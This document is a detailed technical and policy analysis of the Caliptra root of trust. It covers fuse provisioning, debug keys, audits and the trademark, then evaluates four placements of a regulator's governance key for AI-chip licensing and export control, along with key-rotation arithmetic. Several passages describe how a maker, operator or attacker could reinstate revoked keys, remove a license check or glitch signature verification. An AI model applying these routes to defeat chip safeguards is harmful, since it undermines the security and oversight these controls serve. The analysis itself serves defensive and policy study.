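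Caliptra's ROM doesn't enforce the owner's veto over key revocation, so the veto depends on the code that burns the fuses. In passive mode, that code belongs to the maker's part of the chip, and the maker decides which signatures it needs. The maker could accept its own signature alone and revoke keys on a customer's machines without asking. In subsystem mode, if the vendor has given up its signature on the SoC manifest, the owner alone approves the control unit's firmware and could apparently install a version that revokes the vendor's keys.

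Suppose two makers sell accelerators with Caliptra in passive mode. One accepts a request to burn revocation fuses only if the vendor has signed the chip's identifier and the new mask, while the other accepts any request from the server's management controller. Caliptra's attestation would look the same on both chips because it leaves out the revocation masks. On the second chip, an attacker who took over the management controller could burn all four ECDSA revocation bits, and if the ROM enforces the last bit, the chip would never boot again.

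### How fuse values reach Caliptra

In passive mode, the chip maker's boot code or custom circuit copies the fuse values into Caliptra's registers, and Caliptra can't independently check them. If the boot code sent a revocation mask of 0000 instead of 0001, a stolen key would work again and the attestation wouldn't show it. A false vendor hash would be easier to catch, because Caliptra measures the vendor's keys.

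The CHIPS Alliance requires the chip maker to prevent replaceable firmware from reading the fuses that hold secrets, and to keep every fuse value accurate for the life of the chip. The maker should also restrict which part of the chip can write to the fuse registers. The CHIPS Alliance's integration specification includes a setting that fixes this choice at design time.

Chip makers that want FIPS 140-3, the US government's certification for cryptographic modules, must use a hardware circuit to copy the device secret, the owner's random data and the vendor hash, so that boot code doesn't handle those values. This requirement doesn't cover the revocation masks.

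In subsystem mode, Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses itself. The control unit's ROM then copies the remaining values, including the masks, and signals that it has finished.

| Task | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse memory and the voltage for burning it | Chip maker | Chip maker |
| Circuit that controls the fuse memory | Chip maker | Open fuse controller |
| Copying secrets | Maker's boot code or circuit | Caliptra's hardware |
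| Copying revocation masks and minimum SVNs | Maker's boot code or circuit | Control unit's ROM |
| Authorizing a burn in the field | Chip maker | Chip maker, which may use the control unit's firmware |

The chip maker can adapt the control unit's ROM before manufacture, so an error or a backdoor in that ROM could make a revoked key usable again, as bad boot code could in passive mode.

In their 2023 audit, Kisliakov and colleagues pointed out a related weakness of the passive design. The maker's controller is already running when it loads Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra can't verifiably measure the loading code. The chain of measurements therefore starts with the maker's controller. The auditors urged the project to let Caliptra load its own firmware. Subsystem mode partly does this, because Caliptra's ROM fetches its own firmware image, but the control unit's ROM still runs first.

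### Which attackers Caliptra is meant to stop

The CHIPS Alliance classifies attackers by their tools, skill and access to the chip, not by their role. It therefore treats an owner who attacks its own chip as a physical attacker, the same as a thief.

| Type of attack | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Misusing Caliptra's commands, registers or debugging port | Yes |
| Practical attacks on the cryptography, including timing | Yes |
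| Disturbing the chip from outside the package to cause errors | Yes, with defenses as a "strong recommendation" |
| Measuring power use or radiation | Yes, with defenses as a "strong recommendation" |
| Opening the package or removing layers of the chip | No |

For the most valuable secrets, the Alliance assumes that an attacker controls all the replaceable firmware on the chip, including Caliptra's own, so Caliptra erases the working copy of the device secret early in the boot. The threat model also includes power measurements like those in the 2025 ML-DSA study.

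The Alliance excludes attacks on opened packages, but it also lists physical analysis of the fuses as a threat to the device secret, with shielding as the defense. The shielding is part of the physical layout, so its strength varies by maker. Two chips with identical Caliptra code could differ a great deal in how well they resist this analysis.

Factory security is outside Caliptra's scope too. An insider there might put the same device secret into several chips or keep copies of it. In subsystem mode, Caliptra 2.0 can reduce this risk by generating the 512-bit secret with its own random number generator and writing it to the fuses. A vendor may still create the secret elsewhere and load it. Version 2.0 also protects the chip's request for its identity certificate against tampering. Otherwise, an attacker between the chip and the vendor's certificate authority could substitute their own request.

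### Debug keys as a separate authority

Caliptra has a debugging port, normally locked, that engineers use to investigate faulty chips. Unlocking it gives access to Caliptra's processor and, in subsystem mode, the control unit. Whoever can authorize this has power over the chip that doesn't depend on the vendor's or owner's firmware keys.

In passive mode, the maker's circuits tell Caliptra whether debugging is on, so the maker's own rules apply. In subsystem mode, Caliptra's ROM does the checking. During manufacturing, it hashes a 256-bit token and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. For a finished chip, the CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 ROM specification describes a challenge:

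1. The requester asks for one of eight debug levels.
2. The ROM returns the chip's identifier and a random 48-byte number.
3. The requester sends back an authorization token for the ROM to check.

According to the CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, this check uses signatures and public keys. The 2.1.1 fuse map has eight 48-byte entries for those keys, presumably one for each level. Because the challenge is random, a copied answer shouldn't work again. The chip maker decides what each level unlocks on the rest of the chip.

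The vendor chooses the debug keys, because their entries go into the fuses during manufacturing and the vendor then locks that group of fuses. It could share the private key for a limited debug level with a repair company or a large customer. The published procedure doesn't require the owner's consent. The fuse map has dozens of revocation fields for firmware keys but none for debug keys, so a stolen debug key would apparently stay valid for the life of the chip.

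Caliptra limits what a thief could gain from such a key. Before the port opens, Caliptra replaces its secrets with zeros, ones or debugging values, and only a cold boot locks the chip again. An open port also shows up in attestation. The Alliance requires makers to block access to Caliptra's fuses while the port is open on a finished chip, which should prevent the key holder from burning revocation bits if the maker builds the block correctly.

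The guide's table of life-cycle states includes a debug-unlocked version of "production" but not of "production end". A vendor could apparently give up debugging by shipping chips in "production end", though the guide elsewhere describes that state as the end of a chip's useful life. A chip can also move from any state to "scrap" without a token, and this erases its secrets, so chip makers need to restrict access to the life-cycle controller. Otherwise, anyone who reaches it could retire the chip.

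### What the audits covered

Under the Open Compute Project's SAFE program (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), outside firms examine device security. The audit by Kisliakov and colleagues followed the program's requirements. Two consultants spent 30 person-days in August and September 2023 on the ROM, First Mutable Code and the runtime firmware. The hardware code was out of scope, although they looked briefly at the ECDSA circuits and found none of the common mistakes they checked for.

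| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

One high-risk flaw was a race condition in the ROM. By interfering with a shared hashing circuit, another part of the chip could make the ROM verify a clean image but load a malicious one. The other flaw was in the service that signs on behalf of other parts of the chip. Adding an entry to one branch of its records could change the signing key in another branch, so a signature might no longer match its certificate.

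The auditors retested in October, found one more medium-risk problem, and reported that the developers had correctly fixed everything. But the auditors' table marks one informational item "Risk Accepted".

The auditors praised the project's use of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Caliptra's firmware still had hundreds of blocks where programmers had switched off some of Rust's checks. The auditors didn't have time to review them all, so they focused on those an attacker could reach from outside. They found one low-impact memory error in the whole project.

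All this describes version 1.x, which predates the control unit, the ML-DSA accelerator and the ownership commands. CHIPS Alliance slides from 2025 describe Caliptra as SAFE-audited across its hardware code, ROM and firmware. The 2023 audit excluded the hardware code, so that wording implies at least one later review. CHIPS Alliance's *Additional Resources*, the project's list of governance documents, has an entry for only one security assessment report. Anyone buying a chip with Caliptra 2.x should ask which version the auditors examined and whether the report is public.

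### The trademark and its checklist

The project relies on its trademark to keep implementations alike. A manufacturer has to pass a trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra, according to *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a webinar page from the test-equipment vendor Keysight. Many manufacturers combine the audit with a SAFE review.

For subsystem mode, the CHIPS Alliance requires makers to take these blocks unchanged:

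- the Caliptra core
- the life-cycle controller and the fuse controller
- the interface that receives firmware at boot
- the control unit and its interface block

Makers can add their own clocks, mailboxes, firewalls and sensors around them.

The checklist also covers some of the vendor's procedures. The security company Thales, in a brief about its key-protection products, quotes a requirement that the chip's identity certificates, and those of the authorities above them, use specified formats and cryptographic standards. But the CHIPS Alliance says that compliance doesn't depend on anything in its provisioning guide, which explains when to burn each fuse and how to move a chip through its life-cycle states. Two chips could therefore both carry the trademark even if their makers handled those steps differently. The trademark is probably not much evidence of how fuse burning is authorized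 either, since the specification leaves that design open.

A buyer who wants to know whether a particular chip complies could do the following:

1. Check whether the maker uses the Caliptra name. "Silicon root of trust" makes no such claim.
2. Ask for the trademark audit result and any SAFE report, and confirm that they cover the same Caliptra version and the same revision of the silicon.
3. Ask a sample chip for the hash of its ROM with the FW_INFO command, and compare this with the published ROM for that version. A mismatch needs an explanation. A match says nothing about the circuits.
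4. Give the sample an altered image, an outdated one and one signed with a revoked key, and confirm that it refuses all three.
5. Get the maker's rules for fuse burning and debug access in writing.

### How much trust open code replaces

With a closed root of trust, a customer has to take the maker's word for how the chip checks signatures, and a bypass in the ROM could stay hidden for the life of the product. The CHIPS Alliance presented Caliptra in 2022 as an open, community-driven alternative. Competitors and customers can read the same ROM. For example, anyone can look up the race condition that the 2023 audit found in the image check, along with the code that fixed it. On this view, there is no longer any private vendor checking logic that customers have to trust.

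A buyer can't check a finished chip against Caliptra's published design the way they could compile a program's source code and compare the result. The maker has to lay out the circuits, have them manufactured and set up each chip. It could alter part of the design along the way, or leave Caliptra intact and feed it false fuse values. Attestation can't rule out either kind of tampering, because a maker that had kept a copy of the device secret could sign a convincing report without the chip.

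Open code doesn't seem to remove the need to trust the vendor, but it does narrow what the buyer has to take on trust. A maker that wanted to cheat would have to depart from a public design, and a laboratory willing to destroy a few samples might find the difference. Open code helps most against honest mistakes in the shared logic, and much less against a maker that wants to build a backdoor or has been ordered to by its government.

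## Where a governance key could sit in an AI accelerator

A government that wants some control over a chip could openly ask for its own key instead of ordering a hidden change. Researchers have proposed AI accelerators that report to a regulator or treaty body, or that stop working without its permission. Caliptra recognizes only two signers, the vendor and the owner. An outside authority would have to take over one of those roles, become a third signer, or work through the firmware that the vendor and owner sign.

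### What the proposals ask of a key

Some proposals need only a key that belongs to the chip. The chip signs a statement about its location or firmware, and the authority checks the signature. Others put a governance key in the chip, which is the authority's public key, and the chip then follows instructions that the authority signs.

Export officials have no reliable way to learn where AI chips end up, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In a ping-based location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The time that Caliptra's ML-DSA hardware takes to sign would widen that radius by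 only 6 kilometers, though the surrounding firmware would add more.

Offline licensing needs a governance key. Two American think tanks took the idea to policymakers in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND studied expiring licenses and chips that connect at full speed only to a fixed set of other chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that many chips already had much of the necessary security hardware.

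*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that Kulp and colleagues divided licensing into a license, a meter and a throttling action. The meter might count clock cycles or joules of energy. The chip stores the license provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, so it can reject counterfeit licenses. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features of its processors (Intel On Demand).

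James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware, which keeps the chip disabled unless it has an unused license from a regulator. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support this within a year if they had firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Caliptra provides the first two and leaves the memory to the chip maker.

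Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expands it. A separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors the accelerator and can enforce rules, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires that enough of a preset group of stakeholders approve any rule change.

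Later work has mostly concerned who should hold the key and how hard the lock should be to break:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, which a central authority could press by refusing renewals.
- *Governing the Hardware Substrate*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, has auditors or national AI safety institutes sign "leases" for chips.
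- *Resourced Authority* (2026) identifies the holder of the license-signing key as the real governance authority, and suggests a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders whose members must sign together.
- *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small license-checking blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many locks instead of one. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

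Petrie and Aarne cite Caliptra in their bibliography. No published proposal seems to work out where in Caliptra an authority's key would go.

### What the US bills would require

The bill closest to these ideas is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to catch chips that smugglers divert to China. Possible mechanisms under the bill included check-ins with a server and software-based authentication, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

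Its sponsors now hope to pass it as part of the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on December 4 that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, had agreed the day before. The package includes two other bills, neither of which calls for a key on a chip. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

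The Chip Security Act doesn't strictly call for one either. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The definition covers software, firmware and hardware, but also periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Commerce could require only that inspectors count the chips there.

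The Senate bill went further, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would require location verification within 180 days, then a one-year study of additional measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification. Commerce could make some of those measures mandatory within two more years. The study is probably the most likely route for a governance key to enter US law, if it survives in the final text.

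Even then, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes a clause saying the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. The Action Fund describes this as a ban, but the quoted words seem narrower, since they limit what the law requires and leave chip makers free to build such a mechanism voluntarily.

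Companies are also acting on their own. Faisal reported that Nvidia will require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

### Four placements in Caliptra

The analysis of the four placements below is inferred from Caliptra's published design and is not a position taken by the CHIPS Alliance or in the proposals. It assumes an accelerator with Caliptra 2.x, although no vendor has confirmed that any AI accelerator now on sale has it.

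| Placement | What the authority could block | Whom it displaces | Change in silicon | What the others could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor key slot | Nothing | The vendor, in one slot | None | Boot firmware signed with any other slot |
| Owner role | New firmware | The cloud company | None | Boot firmware the authority has already signed. The vendor may be able to remove the authority. |
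| Third signer | New firmware | Nobody | New boot ROM | Boot firmware the authority has already signed |
| License check in vendor firmware | Continued use of the chip | Nobody | None in Caliptra, but the chip needs a meter and a throttle | Sign new firmware without the check, if vendor and owner agree |

### A vendor key slot

The vendor could give the authority one of its four ECDSA slots and the matching ML-DSA slot without changing the chip. The authority would supply its public keys before manufacture, and the vendor would include their hashes in the key descriptors.

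This would let the authority sign firmware but not stop anyone else from doing so. Write E0 for a valid ECDSA signature from the key in slot 0, M0 for a valid ML-DSA signature from slot 0, and so on. The ROM's test for the vendor's approval is then:

```
vendor approval = (E0 or E1 or E2 or E3) and (M0 or M1 or M2 or M3)
```

If the authority held slot 3 in both schemes, the vendor could still sign a release with its slot 0 keys. The image would name slot 0, so the ROM would not check for a signature from slot 3. Because the slots are alternatives, the authority could not veto the release by withholding its signature, and the chip would work normally.

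An authority with the power to sign could boot any firmware on a chip with no owner key hash, without help from the vendor or the owner. If the chip has an owner key hash, the authority would need the owner's signature but not the vendor's. This power might suit an escrow arrangement, in which a trusted body keeps supplying security fixes after the vendor goes bankrupt, but it doesn't suit a body that wants to prevent something.

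The ROM requires both a valid ECDSA signature and a valid ML-DSA signature, but it cannot determine whether they come from the same organization. If the vendor kept all four ECDSA keys and the authority held all four ML-DSA keys, neither could approve an image alone. The authority would therefore have a veto on existing chips.

The split has drawbacks:

- **Weaker protection.** Whoever broke ML-DSA could supply the authority's half, and the vendor could then sign alone.
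- **Other hash slots.** In subsystem mode, the vendor could fill another of the 16 vendor hash slots with keys that are all its own. Caliptra's attestation doesn't report the unused hash slots, so the authority would need another way to check them.
- **The rest of the chip.** The authority would also have to hold one of the delegated manifest keys. Otherwise, its veto would cover Caliptra's own firmware but not the firmware that the manifest lists.

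### The owner role

If a chip's owner key hash belonged to a regulator, the regulator could block any future release of Caliptra's firmware on that chip. In subsystem mode, the veto would extend to the rest of the chip's firmware through the SoC manifest. In passive mode, blocking that other firmware would depend on the vendor's boot code acting on Caliptra's responses.

If a regulator held the owner key, the cloud company would lose the role that Caliptra's designers created for it. Each security fix would have to wait for the regulator's signature, and a company with data centers in ten countries might need signatures from ten regulators. The company could also no longer block unwanted vendor releases unless the regulator agreed to refuse them on its behalf.

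An authority could hold Caliptra's owner key without new silicon, but its control would be fragile. The vendor's boot code supplies the owner key hash at each cold boot, so a vendor could build a chip that ignores the authority's hash. Where ownership transfer is available, the authority would have to lock its key to the chip, or a power cycle would erase it. Even then, the vendor might be able to remove the key with the override meant for repairs.

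A less drastic option is for the cloud company and a regulator to share the owner role. A signing service like the one Hillier and Zhang suggest for tenants could require approval from both. The chip would receive one ordinary owner signature, so only the service would enforce the joint approval. Alternatively, the company could hold the owner's ECDSA key and the regulator the ML-DSA key, so that the chip itself would require both signatures. In either case, whoever holds the locking key could replace the arrangement.

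### A third signer

A required third signature would give the authority a veto over firmware, while the vendor would still vouch for the firmware and the owner would still choose which releases to run. But Caliptra's 2.x ROM and firmware manifest support only two signers.

The addition would require few extra resources on a new chip. A third pair of public keys and signatures would take 7,412 bytes, enlarging the preamble from 16,588 to 24,000 bytes. The authority's key hash would need 384 fuses. The extra verification would add negligible startup time.

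Getting agreement on a third signer would be harder. Under the CHIPS Alliance's trademark rules, a chipmaker couldn't add a signer to the core in subsystem mode on its own and keep the Caliptra name. Changing the shared design would take a three-quarters vote of the four founding companies. If each has one vote, Nvidia alone couldn't block a third signer, but any two founders could.

A maker might avoid the vote by putting the check in the control unit's ROM, which it can adapt before manufacture. That ROM can already check an outside party's ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures against a hash in fuses, since the vendor's ownership override works this way. The same mechanism could check a regulator's signature before the chip's firmware starts.

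Both routes need new silicon, so either would take years to have its full effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

Chip makers are familiar with the idea, however, since Hillier and Zhang have considered a third signature for tenants. If cloud customers asked for this signature, a regulator could use the same mechanism.

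A third signer would control which code runs, but not what the chip does with it or for how long. Once the signer has approved a release, the chip can train any model with it until somebody blocks that release by revoking a key or raising the minimum version. The signer cannot put an expiry date on its signature, because the ROM does not check for one. The dates in the firmware header apply only to certificates. This veto would be of little use to a body that wanted to pause AI training, because the chips would keep running firmware that had already been approved.

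### A license check in vendor firmware

Here Caliptra does its ordinary job, and the vendor's firmware enforces the license. The firmware contains the authority's public key, and the SoC manifest contains the firmware's hash, so nobody can remove the key from the file without making the hash wrong. A design that combines the published proposals could work like this:

1. The firmware generates a random number and sends it to the authority with the chip's identifier.
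2. The authority signs a license containing both values and an allowance, such as 720 hours of operation.
3. The firmware asks Caliptra to verify the signature, then checks that the identifier and random number are its own. An old license or one for another chip fails.
4. A meter counts down the allowance.
5. At zero, the firmware slows or stops the compute units until a new license arrives.

The authority pauses a chip by not renewing its license. If 20,000 accelerators all receive 30-day licenses on June 1 and the authority stops issuing them on June 10, the chips run for another three weeks. Seven-day licenses would cut the wait to a week at most, but the authority would have to sign more than a million a year instead of about 243,000. An outage at the authority would also affect the chips sooner. *Resourced Authority* includes the rule that nothing a model does in use should depend on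 contacting the authority, which favors longer licenses.

A power cut erases a license kept in ordinary memory, and every machine then needs a new one before work can resume. If the meter is stored in flash, an operator could cheat by restoring an earlier reading. The chip could seal each reading with a fuse count, as Caliptra does for ownership records, but daily readings over seven years would burn 2,555 fuses. Rewritable secure memory avoids using up fuses, which is presumably why Petrie lists it as a requirement.

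The check could also go into Caliptra's own runtime firmware, where it would be better protected from the rest of the chip. But that firmware already handles more than 100 commands, according to *Mjolnir* (2026), which describes AI agents that look for vulnerabilities in roots of trust. New commands would give attackers more code to search for vulnerabilities.

An owner acting alone can't remove the license check unless the vendor has cleared the flag that requires a vendor signature on the SoC manifest. The owner could then authorize control firmware without the check, so a vendor that supports licensing should never clear that flag. The vendor should also raise the minimum firmware version once the licensing firmware works, or owners could go back to an older release that doesn't check for a license.

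The vendor and the owner together can remove the check at any time by signing firmware that omits it. The authority has no key in the boot process, so it can't prevent this. A national regulator may be able to deter it, because it can fine or prosecute a vendor in its own country. A treaty body has less protection, because the vendor's government could leave the treaty and order the vendor to sign new firmware that lets the chips run without the other parties' licenses. The choice between a license and a third signer depends largely on whether the authority can enforce the vendor's promise to keep the check.

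FlexHEGs require a group to approve updates, including changes to the approval rules. Caliptra's two fixed signers could not replace this group, but its hardware could verify the group's signatures.

### Blocking compared with attestation

An authority could also do without a governance key. It could collect Caliptra's signed reports, compare the firmware hashes in them with an approved list, and act outside the chip if it found a problem, for instance by withdrawing a cloud company's operating permit or refusing it new export licenses.

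| Situation | Attestation alone | Signature check at boot | Expiring license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator installs unapproved firmware | The report shows it | The chip refuses it | The chip refuses it only if the vendor or owner hasn't signed it |
| Machine runs for months without a restart | The authority can ask at any time | No new check | The allowance runs out |
| Smugglers take the chip to a hidden site | No report arrives | Approved firmware keeps working | The chip stops when the license ends |
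| Operator trains a forbidden model on approved firmware | Not visible | Not blocked | Not blocked until renewal |
| Authority makes a mistake | An inquiry | A delayed update | A stopped data center |

Attestation suits declared data centers whose operators want to stay in good standing, because a missing report is itself a warning and inspectors can visit. Attestation can do little about a chip in an unknown building. An expiring license can still restrict that chip, but it makes every honest operator depend on the licensing authority.

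None of these methods shows what a model is for. Caliptra measures firmware, so a report would be the same whether the accelerator was training a weather model or a weapon-design model. A regulator could make renewal depend on separate evidence about the workload, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly treats hardware attestation as most effective alongside measures such as compute reporting, and notes that most chips don't yet have full governance functions.

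Physical security matters more for blocking than for verification. Petrie and Aarne consider evidence of tampering enough for verification, because fear of discovery deters cheating. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in, since an operator that no longer cares about discovery could otherwise remove the lock. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the package, but an operator trying to escape a license has the chip, the tools and plenty of time to attempt one.

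Petrie and Aarne describe less invasive attacks that could also work, such as replacing the firmware and glitching the signature check. Petrie expects such attacks to be difficult to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. That is some reassurance about smugglers, but less about a state with a few thousand accelerators and a good laboratory.

Because of these weaknesses, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) favors additional checks outside the AI chip. Tightening an accelerator's security can delay the whole product or force a redesign of it, which its maker has commercial reasons to resist. A separate device avoids that conflict, but someone has to stop operators from disconnecting it.

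### The dispute over back doors

The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that mandatory location checks would create weaknesses in the systems that run on American chips, including allies' systems.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that location pings are neither back doors nor kill switches, and that the text of the Chip Security Act excludes kill switches. The reply is persuasive for pings, because a chip that signs a random number with its own key gives the server no way to run code on it or shut it down. The ping software could still have bugs, and it does reveal a location, but Caliptra's attestation already needs much the same mechanisms. The Action Fund also argues that the bill would help American sales,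 because officials who can detect diversion can approve more exports.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also disputed whether the technology is ready, calling the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Its new Fleet Intelligence requirement makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for tracking. Licensing is a harder problem. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, supports both but predicts that some mechanisms will need years of research before they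 are secure.

The Action Fund's defense doesn't cover licenses. A chip that stops when an outside body withholds a signature has a kill switch, as the designers of embedded off-switches openly acknowledge. FlexHEG's supporters answer the back-door charge by calling for the whole design to be open source and open to audit, so that a buyer can see exactly what the authority can and can't do. Caliptra's published code shows that chip makers will accept some of this openness, though publishing code doesn't prove what is in a finished chip.

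Much of the security argument turns on what a thief could do with the authority's private keys, and the four placements differ sharply:

| Placement | What a thief with the authority's keys could do |
|---|---|
| Vendor key slot | Supply the vendor's half of malicious firmware, and boot it on any chip with no owner key hash |
| Owner role | Supply the owner's half, which is useless without the vendor's signature |
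| Third signer | Supply one of three necessary signatures |
| License check | Issue licenses, so that chips keep running when the authority wants them to stop |

A governance key in the vendor slot comes closest to the back door that critics fear, yet it doesn't give the authority a veto. A stolen license key would do the least damage, because it can't authorize code. The risk of a license key is that a cyberattack, a court order or a war could cut the authority off from the chips, which would stop working once their licenses ran out. Critics who worry about foreign customers have a fair point, since a hospital or a military that bought such chips would depend on another government's signature.

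## Rotating and revoking a governance key over a chip's life

If a chip needs an authority's signature, the authority has to protect or replace its key for as long as anyone uses the chip. Caliptra's vendor retires keys with revocation bits and minimum security version numbers (SVNs). The calculations below assume a future chip that gives an authority the same tools, with a fused hash of its own keys and its own revocation mask. No published proposal works out how long such keys would last, so the calculations are this reference's own unless a source is cited.

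### How long accelerators stay in use

Cloud companies retire accelerators seven to nine years after the model's launch, so chips bought later serve for less time. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch. Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both clouds dropped the K80 after about seven.

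Wear doesn't seem to be why data-center GPUs are retired. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined errors on Delta, a research cluster with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Zeoli calculates from Delta's records that operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. At the H100 rate, 94% would still work after seven years, although that rate is based on only 146 days of data.

How long old chips earn money is more disputed. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, predicted in December 2025 that used chips would sell too cheaply to justify a useful life of five or six years. One-year H100 rents had recently bottomed out at $1.70 an hour, but by March 2026 they had reached $2.35. In August the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's debut, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs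 from 2020 can generate profit*. Fortune (2025) cites analysts who say that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity.

Chips stop being used for frontier training sooner. Epoch AI found that, across five recent chip designs, developers trained their largest models on a design for a median of 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. An authority that cares only about frontier training could plan for about four years, but that may be too short because dangerous capabilities may come to need less computing power, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven years seems a reasonable basis for planning, with nine as the long case.

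### When four slots run out

The calculation for four slots assumes the following:

- The authority uses one slot at a time and replaces its ECDSA and ML-DSA keys together.
- It rotates on the same date every year, even if an emergency has forced an extra change.
- All chips of one design carry the same keys, and the first key's year starts when the first chip goes into service.

The fourth key goes into service at the start of year four, and the authority has no key left to replace it at the end of that year. An emergency revocation uses up one key, so coverage ends a year earlier.

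| Design | Keys | Rotation | Coverage | Coverage after one emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fused hash, four slots | 4 | Yearly | 4 years | 3 years |
| Two fused hashes | 8 | Yearly | 8 years | 7 years |
| Sixteen fused hashes | 64 | Yearly | 64 years | 63 years |
| Sixteen fused hashes | 64 | Monthly | 5 years 4 months | 5 years 3 months |
| Root key and SVN counter | 129 operating keys | Monthly | 10 years 9 months | 10 years 8 months |

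Late buyers get less than the table suggests if the factory makes one design for several years. After two years, the last chips leave the factory with two of their four keys already retired, and the authority has to make sure that somebody burns the bits that revoke them. A new set of keys for each production year would fix this. It would also limit the damage from a stolen key, which is why *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends different keys for different batches.

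The authority could also rotate less often. To cover seven years with four keys, it would have to rotate every 21 months, or every 28 months if it held one key back for an emergency.

A vendor could also drop planned rotation and save every spare key for a theft. If the current key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of four thefts in seven years would be about 1 in 5,000. Independence is doubtful, since a thief who breaks into one vault may find all the spares there. Without rotation, a stolen key also stays useful to the thief for the life of the chip if nobody notices the theft. I would still save the spares rather than rotate yearly if a chip had only four slots.

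### More hashes, or a root key

Two fused hashes are enough for seven years of yearly rotation and one emergency. Each key set uses 392 fuses before redundancy, 384 for the hash and four for each of two masks. But if one theft exposed a whole set, the authority would lose up to four years of coverage.

Leaving some of the extra hashes blank would also let the authority create those keys years later, so nobody could steal them in the meantime. But the vendor and owner would sign the firmware that writes the new hash, so they could write a hash of their own instead.

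A root key uses the fuses more efficiently. It would endorse short-lived operating keys for daily use, and the authority would retire each one by raising a security version number (SVN), as Caliptra's vendor can do with its manifest keys.

The counter's 128 steps allow 129 operating keys in succession. Monthly rotation over seven years uses 83 steps and leaves 45 for emergencies. Over nine years, it uses 107 and leaves 21. Weekly rotation would use up the counter in about two and a half years.

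Restarts limit rotation more than the number of counter steps does. If the new minimum takes effect only at a cold boot, as in Caliptra, monthly rotation requires restarting every machine each month. Quarterly rotation needs only 27 steps and 27 restarts in seven years. The authority would also need its own counter, because raising the vendor manifest's counter would block good firmware along with the old key.

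The root key remains the weak point. It would sign only 28 endorsements in seven years of quarterly rotation, so the authority could keep it offline. Four root slots would allow three replacements. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* allows no replacements, because its design wires the authority's public key into the circuits so that nobody can misconfigure it. The design relies instead on shared control of the private key, secure hardware and separate batches.

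### What a revocation costs in time and money

Revoking a key protects a chip only after the chip has received new firmware, gone through a cold boot and had a fuse burned. Suppose thieves copy the authority's key and 20,000 accelerators need a replacement key. If the vendor and the owner take 10 days to test and sign a release, and the owner then restarts 1,000 accelerators a day, the last chip is protected on day 30 and the average chip after about 20 days.

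If each restart costs an hour of rent at $2.35, restarting the fleet costs $47,000. Interrupting a training job that spans thousands of chips would probably cost more, so an owner may prefer to wait for the job to finish, which could add weeks of delay.

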